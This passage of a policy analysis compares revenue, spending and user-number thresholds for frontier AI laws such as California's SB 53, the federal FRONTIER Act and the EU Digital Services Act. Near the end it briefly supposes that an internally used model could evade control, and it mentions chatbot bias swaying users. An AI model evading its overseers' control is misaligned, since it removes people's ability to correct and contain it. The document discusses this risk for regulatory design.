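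So far the higher figure has probably exempted few, if any, known frontier developers. The companies that Epoch AI estimates to be near or above 10^26 operations now have revenues far above $500 million. The increase matters mainly for companies that have not yet reached the frontier.

### Whose revenue counts

SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. xAI had little revenue of its own when it released Grok-3 in February 2025. Bloomberg reported that June that xAI expected about $500 million for the whole year. But Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX, which had billions of dollars in revenue, so SB 53 would probably have treated xAI as a large developer. A start-up with an identical model and ordinary venture investors would have been exempt.

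Investment without control doesn't make two companies affiliates. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, but because they are minority investors, their revenue presumably doesn't count toward Anthropic's total. A large company might therefore avoid the test by financing an independent laboratory, taking a minority stake and licensing the resulting model instead of training one itself. *More on SB 53* raises the general concern that size thresholds favor large buyers who outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt firms.

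The opposite worry is that a company-wide revenue test covers businesses with only a small interest in AI. The post cites a count of around 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Almost all of them fall outside SB 53 because they have not trained a frontier model. The test could discourage a bank from training one, since the bank would immediately take on the full set of duties. But according to the post, such companies would probably license models from specialists anyway, because building one is so expensive.

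Counting only AI revenue would spare the bank but would require rules for dividing up a company's income. Suppose a software company has 10 million customers who each pay $30 a month for office programs with a built-in AI assistant, for total sales of $3.6 billion a year. If it also sells the programs without the assistant for $24, the $6 difference suggests that AI brings in $720 million a year, which is above the threshold. If it stops selling the cheaper version, that comparison is no longer possible. The company might then divide revenue by time spent using each feature and attribute 10% to the assistant, or $360 million, which is below the threshold.

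A test that counts only AI revenue could also miss companies that give their models away. Meta released its Llama models for free download and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Someone would have to decide how much of that advertising income came from AI. Using company-wide revenue avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for a law that applies a compute test first.

### Well-funded laboratories with little to sell

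Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It had no product and said it would not release one before it built superintelligence. At October 2026 prices, $3 billion would pay for about fifteen training runs of 10^26 operations. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, also before it was selling a product. Neither company had announced a model above the compute threshold by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether either was a frontier developer.

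Suppose a laboratory like this trains a model above the threshold and uses it only for its own research. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. It also wouldn't owe the short transparency report, which is due only when a developer releases a model. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would have no regular reporting duty.

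This gap is hard to justify on the legislature's own reasoning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 that large developers must report on internal use because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". That concern applies at least as much to a laboratory that plans not to release its best model for years.

SB 53 offers a way to fix the problem. When the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definition of a large frontier developer, it must aim to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $3 billion in investment is well resourced by any ordinary standard. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 for its first recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of which companies to cover as one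 of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change. One option is to count a company's spending as well as its revenue, as the federal FRONTIER Act would.

### Does the threshold discourage growth?

Economists tend to dislike sharp size thresholds because crossing one can make a company worse off. Suppose the heavier duties cost F dollars a year and a company keeps a fraction m of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Growing past the threshold pays only if the extra sales exceed

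F / m

With F at $3 million and m at 20%, that is $15 million. A company that would otherwise have earned between $500 million and $515 million does better by stopping at $500 million. If many companies do this, revenues should cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for this pattern in France, where many labor laws start to apply at 50 employees. They used company records from 1995 to 2007 and a model of how firm sizes would be distributed without the rules. Firms clustered just below 50 employees. They estimated that the rules cost companies about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

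A Spanish study is closer to SB 53 because it concerns revenue. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors companies reporting more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies clustered below that figure to avoid closer scrutiny. The effect was stronger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, which makes monitoring more effective. Companies may therefore respond to the prospect of inspection alone, possibly by changing what they report rather than how much they sell.

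The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on US banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used the distortion in bank sizes around those thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. They found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Legislators should be cautious about AI companies' predictions of their compliance costs.

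All three studies suggest that some companies will respond to a size threshold, but the size of the response probably doesn't generalize to AI developers, because they grow much faster. A company whose revenue grows fivefold each year will have one annual total between $500 million and $2.5 billion. If that total is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it lands between $500 million and $515 million is ln(1.03) / ln(5), or about 1.8%. Most developers would therefore skip the range in which they could benefit from holding their revenue below the threshold.

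Investors also reward growth. If they value a start-up at 20 times its revenue, giving up $15 million in sales to save $3 million a year would reduce its value by $300 million. Delaying revenue is a more realistic tactic. A company heading for $505 million could move the start of a $10 million contract from December to January and put off the heavier duties for a year. With so few frontier developers, researchers would struggle to tell such a delay from an ordinary business decision.

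More expensive duties would increase the incentive to hold back. In November 2026 the California Governor's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If new standards applied only to large developers and raised the annual cost to $30 million, the zone would run from $500 million to $650 million, and the chance of a fast-growing company landing in it would rise from 1.8% to about 16%.

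## Spending on AI development as a trigger

A threshold on a company's total development spending can cover a well-funded laboratory that has no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made the fullest case for such a threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They want frontier AI laws to apply to large developers as organizations, regardless of the properties of any particular model.

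### The argument for regulating the developer

One argument for using spending as the trigger starts from the premise that some serious failures have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch one.

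Other risks come from how a developer combines or uses its models. In one example, a developer's best model can act skilfully on its own but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Rules that apply to each model separately could miss these risks.

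Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that triggers based on a model's properties work badly. They cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds.

They also list questions that any state has to settle before it can count training compute. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If models keep learning after release, is every use a form of training? If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, is a new model built on that design also covered, even though its own training is below the threshold? Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

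A trigger based directly on dangerous behavior would need no proxy, but some think it is mostly premature. Researchers disagree about which behaviors matter and how to measure them. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous behavior, since finding it would bring them under the law.

They conclude that the law should apply to the company, as much of US banking law does. In their view, frontier AI is more like banking than like pharmaceuticals, because a system with hundreds of millions of users needs constant protection against new kinds of attack. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a batch of pills rarely becomes riskier through anything the manufacturer does after shipping it, but they supervise banks as a whole because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

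The last step is to choose the spending threshold. The sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a new company before it had spent the money. The $1 billion figure is meant only as an illustration. A legislature could also choose to count only spending on computing.

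Much of this argument concerns what a law should require rather than whom it should cover. The risks of algorithm theft and sabotage are good reasons for duties that apply to the whole organization, but a law with a compute trigger can impose such duties too. SB 53 already works partly this way, since one large training run brings a company into scope. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and could be a sensible intermediate step.

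The remaining arguments for a spending trigger are that it is easier to define and goes out of date more slowly, but neither is entirely convincing. The sample definition depends on whether a company's "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with abilities comparable to human cognition, which a developer could dispute. The answer would be obvious for the five to ten US companies the definition is meant to cover, but less so for a company near the threshold.

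The leading companies have changed little, but their budgets have grown very quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, close to the fivefold growth of the largest training runs. Over time, a fixed $1 billion threshold would still cover the leaders, but it would also cover more and more of the companies behind them.

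Better evidence supports counting all development spending instead of the cost of one training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs and found that the final runs made up a minority of the total at both, as at OpenAI. New York's original cost test, which counted only final runs, would have missed most of that spending.

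### California's objection

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". They cited DeepSeek as a small firm with a hugely influential model. They added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as number of employees, while very large companies in other industries would be covered.

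Two of these three objections don't apply to a spending trigger. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy warns against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but spending on AI development is specific to that industry. It would distinguish OpenAI from a supermarket chain, which has far more employees but spends far less on AI research.

The objection based on DeepSeek still applies, and here the two sides differ. Bommasani and colleagues consider it a flaw if a threshold misses an important developer because the developer is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a limit of their approach. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk, but suggest separate rules for the smaller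 companies while there are few enough to supervise, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This limit already matters because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

They also disagree about what the law is for. The California report favors matching the threshold to the harm. The Carnegie paper argues that the main task for now is to find out what the risks are, and that the largest developers are the best place to look. That approach suits a law that mostly requires disclosure better than one that lets officials block dangerous models, because a blocking law has to reach those models whoever builds them.

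### The proposals

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave two examples of possible cutoffs: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and development or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The company invited start-ups to suggest other figures.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a more definite test in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

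A company needs to pass only one of the two financial tests, so the spending test would cover a laboratory that sells nothing, as well as a company like Meta, whose advertising income might not count as AI revenue. The duties in this framework are heavier than those in the state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, arguing that transparency is no longer enough. Anthropic passes both financial tests, so its choice of thresholds mainly affects which competitors would share its duties.

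The federal FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In June 2026, that draft defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill introduced in July replaced this threshold with two tiers based on both revenue and spending.

| Proposal | Training compute | Revenue | AI development spending | Financial tests to pass |
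|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | No test | No test | Over $1 billion a year | Spending only |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Figure left open | About $100 million a year | About $1 billion a year, or the same in capital spending | Either |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, from AI | Over $1 billion a year | Either |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Both |
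| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Both |

The FRONTIER Act figures are from the July text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Representative Trahan had since revised the bill and that other members of Congress had put forward two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

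Under the July text, a developer adds up the previous 36 months on the first day of every month. It therefore doesn't have to wait for a new calendar year before its status changes, as it would under SB 53. If a company's spending grows by a factor of g each year and reached S in the latest year, its three-year total is

S × (1 + 1/g + 1/g²)

A company with steady spending reaches $1 billion over three years by spending about $333 million a year. If spending quadruples every year, the two earlier years add only 31% to the latest year's spending, so the company reaches $1 billion when it spends about $762 million in the latest year. In both cases, the bill's lower spending threshold is easier to reach than Anthropic's $1 billion a year.

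The bill's weakness is that a developer must meet both tests. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape the "very large" tier. He would cover any developer that meets either test.

The gap is wider than that because the lower tier also requires revenue. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would not even count as large, so it would have only the basic duties, with no safety framework or audit. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend its model in an emergency, since Trahan's office describes that power as covering any frontier developer, but officials would have no audit from which to learn that a suspension was needed.

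The $50 million revenue test seems to add little once a developer has spent $1 billion, because it can exempt only companies that spend heavily and sell almost nothing. Even those companies may not be exempt, depending on how revenue is counted, because the bill doesn't define gross revenue. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank at 4% interest would receive $120 million a year. If interest counts as revenue, the laboratory would exceed the $50 million threshold even if it had no customers.

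### What counts as development spending

The bill's definition of development spending covers money paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It applies however the company treats the money in its accounts or tax returns, so a developer can't lower its total by recording research as a long-term asset. But this also means that no existing line in the accounts shows the total. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that monetary cost is hard to compare across developers.

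The definition also covers more than frontier models. It uses an existing federal definition of AI that includes any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set goals. Spending on a carmaker's self-driving research or on software that chooses which advertisements people see would therefore count. This doesn't affect most companies, because they have not trained a frontier model, but a company that trains one and spends heavily on other AI could be placed in a higher tier than its frontier work would justify. The Carnegie definition avoids this by counting only work on general-purpose models.

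Running a finished model for customers is not on the list, so a developer has to separate what it spends on that computing from what it spends on research. The same chips often do both. If a company spends $1.8 billion on computing over three years, its development spending is $1.08 billion if it attributes 60% to development, but only $900 million, below the $1 billion mark, if it attributes 50%. An auditor could check usage logs, but some work is hard to classify. For example, a developer may use customers' conversations to improve its next model.

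It is similarly unclear whether shares given to staff count as spending. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, each receiving $300,000 a year in cash and $700,000 in shares. Over three years, their pay comes to $450 million if only cash counts and $1.5 billion if shares count too. Epoch AI includes shares given to staff when it breaks down company spending. The bill doesn't mention shares, although "incurred" probably covers them.

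Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the bill's $1 billion threshold. Casper and colleagues proposed an exemption for work that only reduces risk, but the bill doesn't include one. Few companies will ever spend close enough to $1 billion for the exemption to matter.

The largest accounting question is how to count spending on chips. Suppose a cluster costs $3 billion, lasts five years and is used for development half the time. A company could buy it, or rent the same capacity for $1 billion a year, including electricity and the owner's profit. If the company buys the cluster, a law could count the development share of the price when the company pays, or spread it over the life of the chips, as accountants normally do. The table gives the total development spending counted over the previous 36 months in each case.

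| End of year | Bought, counted when paid | Bought, spread over five years | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | $0 | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

The research is identical in all three cases. If chips count when the company pays for them, a buyer reaches $1 billion at once but falls back to zero in the fourth year, while the chips are still running. If the buyer spreads the cost over time, it never reaches $1 billion. A renter reaches it after two years. The July text seems to count chips when the company pays for them, while Anthropic's framework and the Carnegie sample law don't settle which method applies. Pricing each hour of use at market rates, as SB 1047 did for training runs, would treat buyers and renters alike.

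Renting can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's rent for research computing would count as its development spending. But the bill doesn't specify whose development the spending must support, so what SpaceX originally paid for the same chips might also count toward its total.

Discounts, by contrast, lower a laboratory's measured spending. A cloud company that invests in a laboratory might charge it half price, which would turn $1.2 billion of research computing into $600 million of spending. If the cloud company doesn't control the laboratory, the two are not affiliates, and neither would count the discount as development spending. Similarly, when a laboratory is a joint venture that two companies own equally and neither controls, its spending may not count toward either owner's total.

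Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with developers that split their spending among several companies to avoid the trigger. Judges and regulators already treat such companies as one in corporate, bankruptcy, labor and banking law, and with so few frontier developers the attempt would be obvious. This should work for subsidiaries under one owner, but it helps less with genuinely independent partners or honest disagreements about what counts as research.

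The U.S. House bill defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, and Congress presumably intended the same.

A spending threshold is hardest to apply to foreign developers. A company that employs a thousand researchers at $1 million each spends $1 billion in a year, but at $200,000 each it would take five years to spend that much. A dollar threshold is therefore more lenient toward a laboratory in a country with lower wages, even if its models are just as capable. Officials may also have no accounts to check. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending only because they were selling shares, and DeepSeek has had no such reason. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would fall outside both Anthropic's 2026 test and the FRONTIER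 Act regardless of spending, because they are below the compute thresholds. Their developers' spending would determine coverage only under the Carnegie version.

A company far above the threshold couldn't escape it by these methods alone. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on research can't plausibly relabel enough of it to report less than $1 billion. To get below the threshold, it would have to do much less research, which would probably slow its progress toward more dangerous models. In this respect spending is a better trigger than revenue, since a company can hold back sales without changing its models.

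### Which companies would pass

The FRONTIER Act names no companies, so placing companies in its tiers requires estimates. OpenAI is the clearest case. Its estimated spending on research computing in 2024 and 2025 totals $14 billion, excluding staff and any spending in 2026. The true figure would have to be almost 30% lower to fall below $10 billion. OpenAI's revenue is also well above $5 billion.

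Anthropic probably joined the bill's top tier this year. Using press reports from December 2025, Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, and its revenue at $4.5 billion. If training spending grew fourfold a year, like its overall compute spending, it was about $0.3 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and would be around $16 billion in 2026. Anthropic's training spending over the previous 36 months would then have passed $1 billion in late 2024 and $10 billion around June 2026. The bill's lower tier could therefore have covered Anthropic throughout 2025, when SB 53's revenue test would probably have exempted it. These dates are rough, because the growth rate is for all computing and the training figure may leave out some staff and security costs.

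Google and Meta almost certainly spend enough, though neither publishes a separate total for AI development. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $49 billion of research and development across all its businesses in 2024, and Meta reported about $44 billion. A quarter of either company's figure for that year alone would exceed $10 billion. It is less clear whether SpaceXAI spends enough. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company, then called xAI, was using up about $1 billion a month, but much of that went on data centers, so the answer depends on how the law counts chips.

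| Company | Likely tier if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Confidence in the spending figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very large | High |
| Anthropic | Very large since about mid-2026 | Fairly high |
| Google and Meta | Very large | High, though neither reports AI separately |
| SpaceXAI | Very large | Moderate; depends on the treatment of chips |
| Safe Superintelligence | Basic duties only, unless it has over $50 million in revenue | Low; it publishes no accounts |

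The condition in the table's second column is often the harder one to confirm. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI, xAI and probably Anthropic above 10^26 FLOP, but Google and Meta have not published the compute used for their latest models. All the likely frontier developers with substantial sales appear to belong in the top tier, so the middle tier may be nearly empty at first. The middle tier would matter mainly for newcomers, whose spending outsiders know least about.

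## User numbers as a trigger

User numbers measure how many people a company's products reach, rather than how much it spends on AI. The main law with a user-based trigger is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates services that carry other people's content or help people find it, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, takes on extra duties once the European Commission designates it as "very large".

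The threshold exists because, according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union, services of this size can cause different risks to society from those of smaller ones. A designated company must assess and reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to some of its data. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5%, to keep it at about a tenth of that population. Unlike a threshold in dollars or operations, a user threshold doesn't become outdated as chips get cheaper.

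### From visitors to designation

The law counts "active recipients", a wider group than customers or registered users. On a platform, this group includes anyone who sees content posted by others, even without logging in, clicking or buying, and anyone who posts content, including traders and advertisers. On a search engine, it includes only people who submit a query and see results.

The company averages its monthly totals over six months. Suppose a growing service has 38, 41, 44, 47, 50 and 53 million users in successive months. Its average is 45.5 million, so it passes the 45 million threshold even though it was below it for the first three months.

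Someone who uses both a website and its app should count once, where possible. But companies are not allowed to track people just to remove duplicates, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Double counting can matter near the threshold. If a service sees 50 million devices, and 15% of its users have two each while the rest have one, it has about 43.5 million users. Companies may leave out bots they can identify.

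Each company must publish its figure at least every six months, and regulators can ask for more frequent figures if a service is growing fast. Under Article 33, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a service that crosses the threshold takes on the extra duties only after the Commission issues a decision designating it. The Commission can use the company's figure or any other information, so a company can't avoid designation by refusing to publish. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the designation ends only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

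The EU still has no binding method for counting users. Garot notes in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Such choices could decide a close case. The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million users before its designation in August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*, so a method that gave a figure 4% lower would have kept it below the threshold.

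Meta and TikTok challenged their supervision fees, which depend on user numbers. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled that the Commission must set a single method for counting users in a formal legal act, and gave it a year to do so. The Commission appealed. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had made setting the method a lower priority.

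### How Zalando disputed its count

The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part of the business is an online platform under the DSA, because it carries other people's content. In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando based on a count of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando said the right figure was about 30 million, calculated from the value of outside sellers' sales.

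Sales are a poor measure of exposure because a visitor can look at an outside seller's shoes and then buy Zalando's own, or nothing. The General Court upheld the designation in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, they shared one page, and customers learned who was selling it only after choosing details such as a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed.

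A company that can't separate the users who count from those who don't must count everyone, which gives it a reason to keep better records. According to Garot, the court accepted that its broad definition may lead some companies to overcount. It reasoned that designation depends only on passing the threshold, so the exact number doesn't matter. That is true for a service far above the 45 million threshold by any counting method, but Zalando's two figures fall on opposite sides of it.

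Zalando appealed in November 2025. It argues, among other things, that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

Amazon argued that legislators could have used qualitative criteria or a simple presumption instead of a user threshold. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). The Commission had considered judging each platform's social and economic effects, but decided that this would be slower, costlier and less certain, and Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost. The court checked only whether legislators had made an obvious error, so its ruling establishes that the threshold is lawful but provides little evidence of how well user numbers track risk.

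### ChatGPT under a law for platforms

OpenAI publishes user figures for ChatGPT's search function, not for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
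| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

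If the six-month average grew at a steady rate between March and September 2025, it passed 45 million in mid-April 2025, about 20 months before the duties begin. Part of the delay came from the reporting cycle, since OpenAI's next figure was not due until the autumn, but most of it came from deciding whether the law applied to a chatbot. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still assessing this in April 2026. By September 2026, ChatGPT search had more than four times the threshold number of users.

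The law does not fit ChatGPT well because it deals mainly with content that other people supply, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and treats it as a search engine because it can search the web to answer prompts, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

That leaves open which users should count. The DSA counts someone as a search user only if they see "indexed" information, meaning material from an organized store of web pages. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice and gets an answer from what the model learned in training sees no indexed information. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) still argues for counting every ChatGPT user, because the software determines when to search and runs a search for at least 46% of prompts.

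They also see ChatGPT as partly a platform, because users can publish custom versions with their own instructions for others to use. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use these custom versions, so the 45 million test can't yet be applied to them.

It is also unclear which parts of ChatGPT the new duties cover. When the Commission assessed WhatsApp, it counted users of the Channels broadcasting feature, which had 51.7 million, according to PYMNTS. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate its functions, and that the status of ordinary chat remains open. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", which might include chat. This matters because people are more likely to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through long personal conversations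 than through web searches.

### User counts in AI law

The EU AI Act uses user numbers to help identify models with systemic risk, alongside its compute presumption and several capability criteria. Under Annex XIII (as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*), the Commission must consider whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume that it does if the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for them.

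Even above 10,000 business users, the presumption concerns only the model's market impact, which is one criterion among several. The Act is also unclear about whether reach alone could be enough. Its preamble refers to models with high-impact capabilities "or" significant market impact due to reach, but its definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The developer of a popular but fairly weak model could cite the definition to argue that the model is exempt.

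Counting businesses can misrepresent how many people a model reaches. Ten thousand firms with five employees each count as 10,000 business users but might put a model in front of only 50,000 people, while a single bank that uses the model to answer 20 million customers counts as one. Counting only registered users also rewards a developer for letting people use its chatbot without an account, even though this makes the chatbot easier to access.

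California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a watermarking law. Covered companies must offer a free tool for detecting content their system made and put hidden marks in the images, video and audio it generates. A later amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026.

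| Law | Who counts | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | People who use the service in the EU, registered or not | 45 million, averaged over six months | Extra duties after designation |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Businesses registered in order to use the model | 10,000 | Presumption of high market impact |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered end-users | None stated | One factor for the Commission to weigh |
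| California SB 942 | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Detection and marking duties |

SB 942 doesn't define "visitor" or "user", or specify that the million must be in California. It also sets no averaging period, so a service with 1.3 million users in one month and 800,000 in the next could be covered in the first month but not the second. These gaps are tolerable because the duties are fairly light and most well-known image generators are far above the threshold.

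### Which harms grow with the number of users

In October 2025, the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The study defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and focuses on harms that would not arise if few people used the model.

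They worry mainly about bias in chatbots, which affect what their users read and how they understand it. If a chatbot tends to argue against regulating AI when asked, each conversation may change very little, but millions could shift public opinion. Even a model that isn't among the most capable can do this. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that it is almost certainly causing harm already, mostly through ordinary use. They propose that developers above a certain size report monthly user counts to the regulator, which would consider the counts alongside other evidence.

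A simple calculation shows why user numbers suit some harms and not others. If each of N users has a chance p of becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, the expected number of people harmed is

N × p

Misuse works differently, because one successful attacker may be enough. If each user has a chance q of being someone able and willing to cause a catastrophe with the model, the chance that at least one such person is among the users is

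1 − (1 − q)^N

The table uses invented values, with p at one in 10,000 and q at one in 10 million.

| Users | Expected number of dependent users | Chance of at least one capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 63% |
| 45 million | 4,500 | 99% |
| 90 million | 9,000 | 99.99% |

When a service grows from 45 to 90 million users, the number of people who depend on it doubles, but the chance that at least one user is an attacker barely changes because it was already close to 100%. That chance is substantial even at one million users, far below the DSA's threshold. The table probably understates the danger from small services, because someone planning an attack would look for the most useful model, however few people used it.

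User numbers are an imperfect trigger even for dependence, because they don't measure how people use a product. Suppose 1% of a companion app's 2 million users become dependent, compared with 0.01% of a search assistant's 50 million. The app harms 20,000 people and the assistant 5,000, but a threshold of 45 million users covers only the assistant. Hours of use might be a better measure for this harm. User numbers also leave out people who are harmed without using the product, such as those deceived by a fake video that one user made.

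User thresholds leave more serious gaps for the catastrophic risks in the US frontier laws. A model that its developer uses only for its own research has no outside users, yet it could evade control or help an employee do harm. If thieves steal a model's weights before release, the official user count stays at zero while they use it. A user threshold would exempt both models, whereas a compute threshold could cover them before training finished.

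### Users whom nobody can count

A developer that runs its own chatbot can count accounts and visits. Once it publishes a model's weights, it loses that information. It may know how many times people downloaded the files from one site, but that doesn't show how many people use the model. One person might download a model five times and never run it, while a company might download it once and serve 10 million customers. People can also copy the files to other sites or train new versions under different names. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether users of a modified version count toward the original.

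Products built on another company's model cause a similar problem. A travel company might pay OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model and use it to run a customer-service chat. The developer sees one business account and a stream of requests, but may not know how many people sent them.

The developer could ask its business customers for their user numbers, but adding them up would count some people more than once. Suppose one app has 20 million users, another has 30 million, and 10 million people use both. The sum is 50 million, but the model reaches only 40 million people. To remove the duplicates, the companies would have to compare personal data, so applying a safety law would damage privacy. An app may also split its requests between two models, so its user total might overstate the reach of both.

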